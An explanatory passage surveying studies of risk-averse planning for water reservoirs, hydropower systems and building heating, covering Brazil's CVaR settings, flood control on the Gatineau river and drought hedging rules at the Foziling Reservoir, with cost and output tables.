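Khojaste and colleagues' second case is a hydropower reservoir based on the Waitaki catchment in New Zealand. Thermal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and unmet demand costs $1,000, while overflow carries no penalty beyond the lost water. Drought is therefore the only risk the planner has to guard against, and with greater risk aversion it switches to thermal power while the lake is still fairly full. Khojaste and colleagues report the policies for this case but no simulated costs or shortages. The cautious policies also become erratic when the lake is high in the wettest months, and a small change in level can produce a very different mix of hydro and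 thermal power. Khojaste and colleagues suspect that numerical problems in the linear programs cause this.

### Saving water for a drought

In *Risk-Averse Feasible Policies for Large-Scale Multistage Stochastic Linear Programs*, Guigues and Sagastizábal measured the cost of guarding against drought in part of Brazil's power system. Their model covers four years in monthly steps. It has 44 thermal plants and four regions, each with one reservoir that represents all of the region's dams. Unmet demand costs R$4,170 per MWh, about four times the cost of power from the most expensive thermal plant.

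The risk-averse planner computes a new plan every month. For all later months, it limits the probability of failing to meet demand and of letting a reservoir fall below 20 per cent of its capacity. The risk-neutral planner computes its policy once, at the start. The table gives total costs in millions of reais over 10,000 simulated inflow sequences.

| | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, replanned monthly | Risk-averse, planned once |
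|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 62.5 | 69.4 | 88.6 |
| Standard deviation | 102.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Cost exceeded in 90% of runs | 0.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 |
| Cost exceeded in 5% of runs | 267 | 132 | 126 |
| Cost exceeded in 1% of runs | 420 | 174 | 151 |

With monthly replanning, the risk-averse planner's mean cost was 11 per cent higher than the risk-neutral planner's, but its 99th-percentile cost was less than half as high. It kept the reservoirs fuller for most of the period. The risk-neutral planner was cheaper in most runs, but it was the only one that left any demand unmet. Poor optimisation explains little of these differences, because the risk-neutral planner's mean cost was within about 2.5 per cent of the computed lower bound.

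The extra cost of risk aversion is probably higher than 11 per cent, since only the risk-averse planner could replan. When both policies were computed only once, the risk-averse one cost 42 per cent more than the risk-neutral one. Guigues and Sagastizábal had also reduced the variability of the inflows, because their statistical model otherwise produced too many negative values. They therefore present the results as an illustration of the method, not a forecast for Brazil.

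A study of the Foziling Reservoir in China gives a simple rule for how much water to hold back. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Hedging Rules for Water Supply Reservoir Operations under Forecast Uncertainty*, consider an operator who decides each month how much to deliver and how much to store, using an uncertain forecast. They assign a value to delivered water and to stored water. If both values are quadratic and no capacity limit applies, the delivery that maximises the average benefit of the worst fraction α of outcomes is the risk-neutral delivery for a lower forecast:

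forecast used = actual forecast + average of the worst fraction α of forecast errors

The last term is negative because the worst errors are those where less water arrives than predicted. At Foziling, the monthly forecast error has a standard deviation of 40 million cubic metres. If the errors are normally distributed, the worst 10 per cent average about −70 million, so an operator with a forecast of 130 million would plan as if only 60 million were available.

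In this example, the cautious rule raised the average benefit of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes by 5.3 per cent but lowered the mean benefit by 2.7 per cent. Halving the forecast error helped far more, raising the average of the worst 10 per cent by nearly 53 per cent and the mean by 3.4 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also ran the rules on 49 years of recorded inflows. In a 1976 drought, the largest monthly shortage was 74.2 per cent of demand with a cautious rule based on the worst 30 per cent of outcomes, and 79.4 per cent with the risk-neutral rule. The cautious rule raised the benefit over that drought by only 0.4 per cent. The cautious rules caused smaller but more frequent shortages in dry years and spilled more water. In wetter years, their worst monthly shortage could be larger than under the risk-neutral rule.

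### Brazil's official settings

Brazil uses CVaR to run its national power system. Its planning models work backwards through time, and at each stage they minimise the immediate cost plus

(1 − λ) × mean future cost + λ × CVaR_α of future cost

Here λ is the weight on the costliest outcomes, and "(15,40)" in Brazilian documents means α = 15 per cent and λ = 40 per cent. As da Costa points out, this is equivalent to giving the costly inflow scenarios more weight. At (15,40), each outcome in the worst 15 per cent has a weight of about 3.3 times its probability (0.6 + 0.4/0.15), and each of the others has a weight of 0.6 times its probability.

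The Electricity Sector Monitoring Committee (CMSE), a government body, chooses the settings. The first three columns of the table come from CMSE's *Análise das contribuições da CE CT PMO/PLD 001/2026* (2026), and the last follows from the formula.

| In force from | α | λ | Weight of a costly outcome relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | 2.3 |
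| January 2020 | 50% | 35% | 2.1 |
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% | 3.2 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 40% | 5.4 |

The change in 2025 was meant to keep caution roughly constant as Brazil introduced a new version of its main planning model, although it looks like a large increase in caution. According to Miguel (2025), the official review found that the old pair (25,35) made the new model too permissive about risk compared with the previous one. In a presentation, Abraceel (2024), an association of power traders, recommends (15,40) because it brings the new model's risk aversion close to the old model's, lowers the cost of thermal generation and meets the committee's security criteria. The same α and λ can produce different behaviour in two models of the same power system, so a setting that works in one country's model may not suit another's.

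Besides CVaR, the models have a minimum storage level for each region. According to the minutes of a CMSE meeting, the committee set these minimums for 2026 at 20 per cent in the Southeast, 23.3 per cent in the Northeast, 28 per cent in the North and 30 per cent in the South. It kept the CVaR settings at (15,40) for operation and prices, and at (25,35) for planning new power plants. The decision for 2027 was due by 20 May 2026, according to *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), a technical report from the grid operator, ONS, and the power market's clearing house, CCEE. The committee made it on 10 June. It kept the 2026 CVaR settings and changed the minimum storage levels in the North and Northeast, according to the energy ministry's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*.

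These decisions are politically sensitive because the same models calculate power prices. A planner that gives dry scenarios more weight values stored water more and turns to thermal plants sooner. Freire (2026) reports in *Debate on risk aversion in the electricity sector gains political pressure* that the choice for 2027 could directly affect what households and industry pay.

da Costa objects that the CVaR of cost controls shortages only indirectly, since costs also depend on fuel prices. An alternative is to limit the CVaR of unmet demand itself. In a test on a model of Brazil with 157 hydro and 119 thermal plants, da Costa required that unmet demand in the worst 4 per cent of cases average no more than 5 per cent of the load. The planner found the necessary penalty with a Lagrange multiplier in 12 rounds. It came to an extra R$290 per MWh on shortages above a threshold, on top of the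 ordinary cost of R$3,100. A surcharge of less than 10 per cent was therefore enough to meet the limit, which suggests that the original penalty was already close to what the limit required.

### Making room for a flood

On the Gatineau river in Québec, the main flood danger is spring snowmelt. Baskatong, a large reservoir, lies upstream of the town of Maniwaki, which had serious floods in 1929, 1936, 1947 and 1974. *A robust optimization model for the risk averse reservoir management problem* (Gauvin, Delage and Gendreau, 2015) minimises the CVaR of the total water above the limits over 30 days, with extra weight on critical places. In its simplest policy, each day's release is a fixed amount plus a linear function of the inflows so far. No policy can prevent every flood. In a scenario where inflow stays two standard deviations above its mean all month, Baskatong floods even if the planner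 knows every inflow in advance.

The degree of risk aversion made surprisingly little difference. Gauvin and colleagues tried minimising the average, the average of the worst half of outcomes, and the worst case. In simulation, minimising the worst case often led to larger floods at Baskatong than the other two objectives did, even among the most extreme outcomes. Their model covers only inflows within three standard deviations of the mean, and a few simulated inflows outside that range largely determined the results.

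The form of the policy mattered more. Gauvin and colleagues tested several types on 12 years of recorded inflows. One planner, which considered only two extreme inflows at each branching point, avoided every violation at the Baskatong reservoir by emptying it, but this sent far too much water past the town of Maniwaki. A planner that ignored uncertainty also caused large excess flows there. Summed over all days, the excess flow at Maniwaki was roughly 9,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second for these two planners, and at most about 2,300 for the others. The term "flood-averse" is therefore still too vague for a river with a town on it, because a planner can protect the reservoir by flooding the town.

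The linear policies broke limits only in the six years that Gauvin and colleagues had not used for calibration, which were wetter than the calibration years. More elaborate policies reduced the calculated bound on flood risk by up to 88 per cent but did not consistently do better on the recorded inflows. They took up to 67 hours to compute, while the linear ones took 12 seconds to 9 minutes.

*Stochastic multi-objective optimization for flood control in multi-reservoir systems* (Argoubi and Mili, 2025) reports larger gains from planning releases for five linked reservoirs in Tunisia's Medjerda basin. Over 93 per cent of simulated scenarios met both the storage and the flood limits, compared with 60 to 70 per cent under traditional operating rules. Coordinated releases cut peak flows by 25 to 30 per cent. The study compared its planner with fixed rules, so it does not show how much of the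 gain a risk-neutral planner would have achieved. The planner also used 10 representative scenarios in place of the original 1,000, which can easily remove the rarest floods.

### When caution produces more power

Drought aversion usually reduces output, but in one recent hydropower study it increased output. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydroelectric Generation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainties* (Cohn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) simulates three identical 750-megawatt plants in a row on a river modelled on the Columbia. The paper is another version of the work on joint limits described earlier. The reservoirs start at 10 per cent of capacity, and a drought passes down the river. The planner maximises energy output while limiting the probability that any reservoir leaves its permitted range to 5 per cent.

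Cohn and colleagues compared three assumptions about errors in the inflow forecast. The third assumption is that a large release upstream makes the inflow downstream harder to predict, a pattern they found in the data.

| Assumed forecast error | Energy over 84 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 122,070 MWh |
| Constant variance | 133,390 MWh |
| Variance that grows with upstream releases | 137,000 MWh |

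The most cautious planner produced 12 per cent more energy than the one that assumed perfect forecasts. Its larger safety margin kept the water higher, and water that falls further yields more energy per cubic metre. But all three planners optimise one hour at a time and put no value on water left for later, and the safety margin made up for this. A planner that looked several days ahead might have saved the water without the margin, so the 12 per cent gain is not evidence that a cautious planner produces more energy than a good risk-neutral one.

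Cohn and colleagues then tested the fixed release schedules in simulated droughts of varying severity. Allowing for the effect of upstream releases lowered the violation rate in mild droughts, but violations were unavoidable in severe ones under either assumption about the variance. They present the results as colour maps and give no overall rates. Their measure of violations counts only water below the lower limit, although the constraint covers both limits, so the tests don't measure flooding. They also set the influence of recent forecast errors to a hundredth of its estimated value to avoid inflated margins.

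### The cost of a warmer room

A safety margin in a heated building can be much cheaper than one in a reservoir. In steady weather, the heat a room needs is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Suppose the minimum indoor temperature is 20°C, the outdoor temperature is 5°C, and the room's temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, as in the earlier example.

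| Average temperature | Share of steps below 20°C | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C | 15.9% | |
| 20.8°C | 5% | +2% |
| 21.2°C | 1% | +4% |
| 21.5°C | 0.1% | +7% |

Making cold time steps 16 times rarer takes only about 4 per cent more heat. This helps explain why a strict comfort limit did as well as the best-tuned penalty in the building tests of Chen and colleagues. In the single reservoir, a limit of 0.1 per cent on overflow left the owner almost 20 units short of water on an average day.

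More accurate control needs even less extra heating, and better forecasts brought a similar benefit at Foziling. If the controller halves the standard deviation to a quarter of a degree, an average of 20.6°C keeps cold steps to 1 per cent, and heating rises by only about 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that the heating has spare capacity even on the coldest nights.
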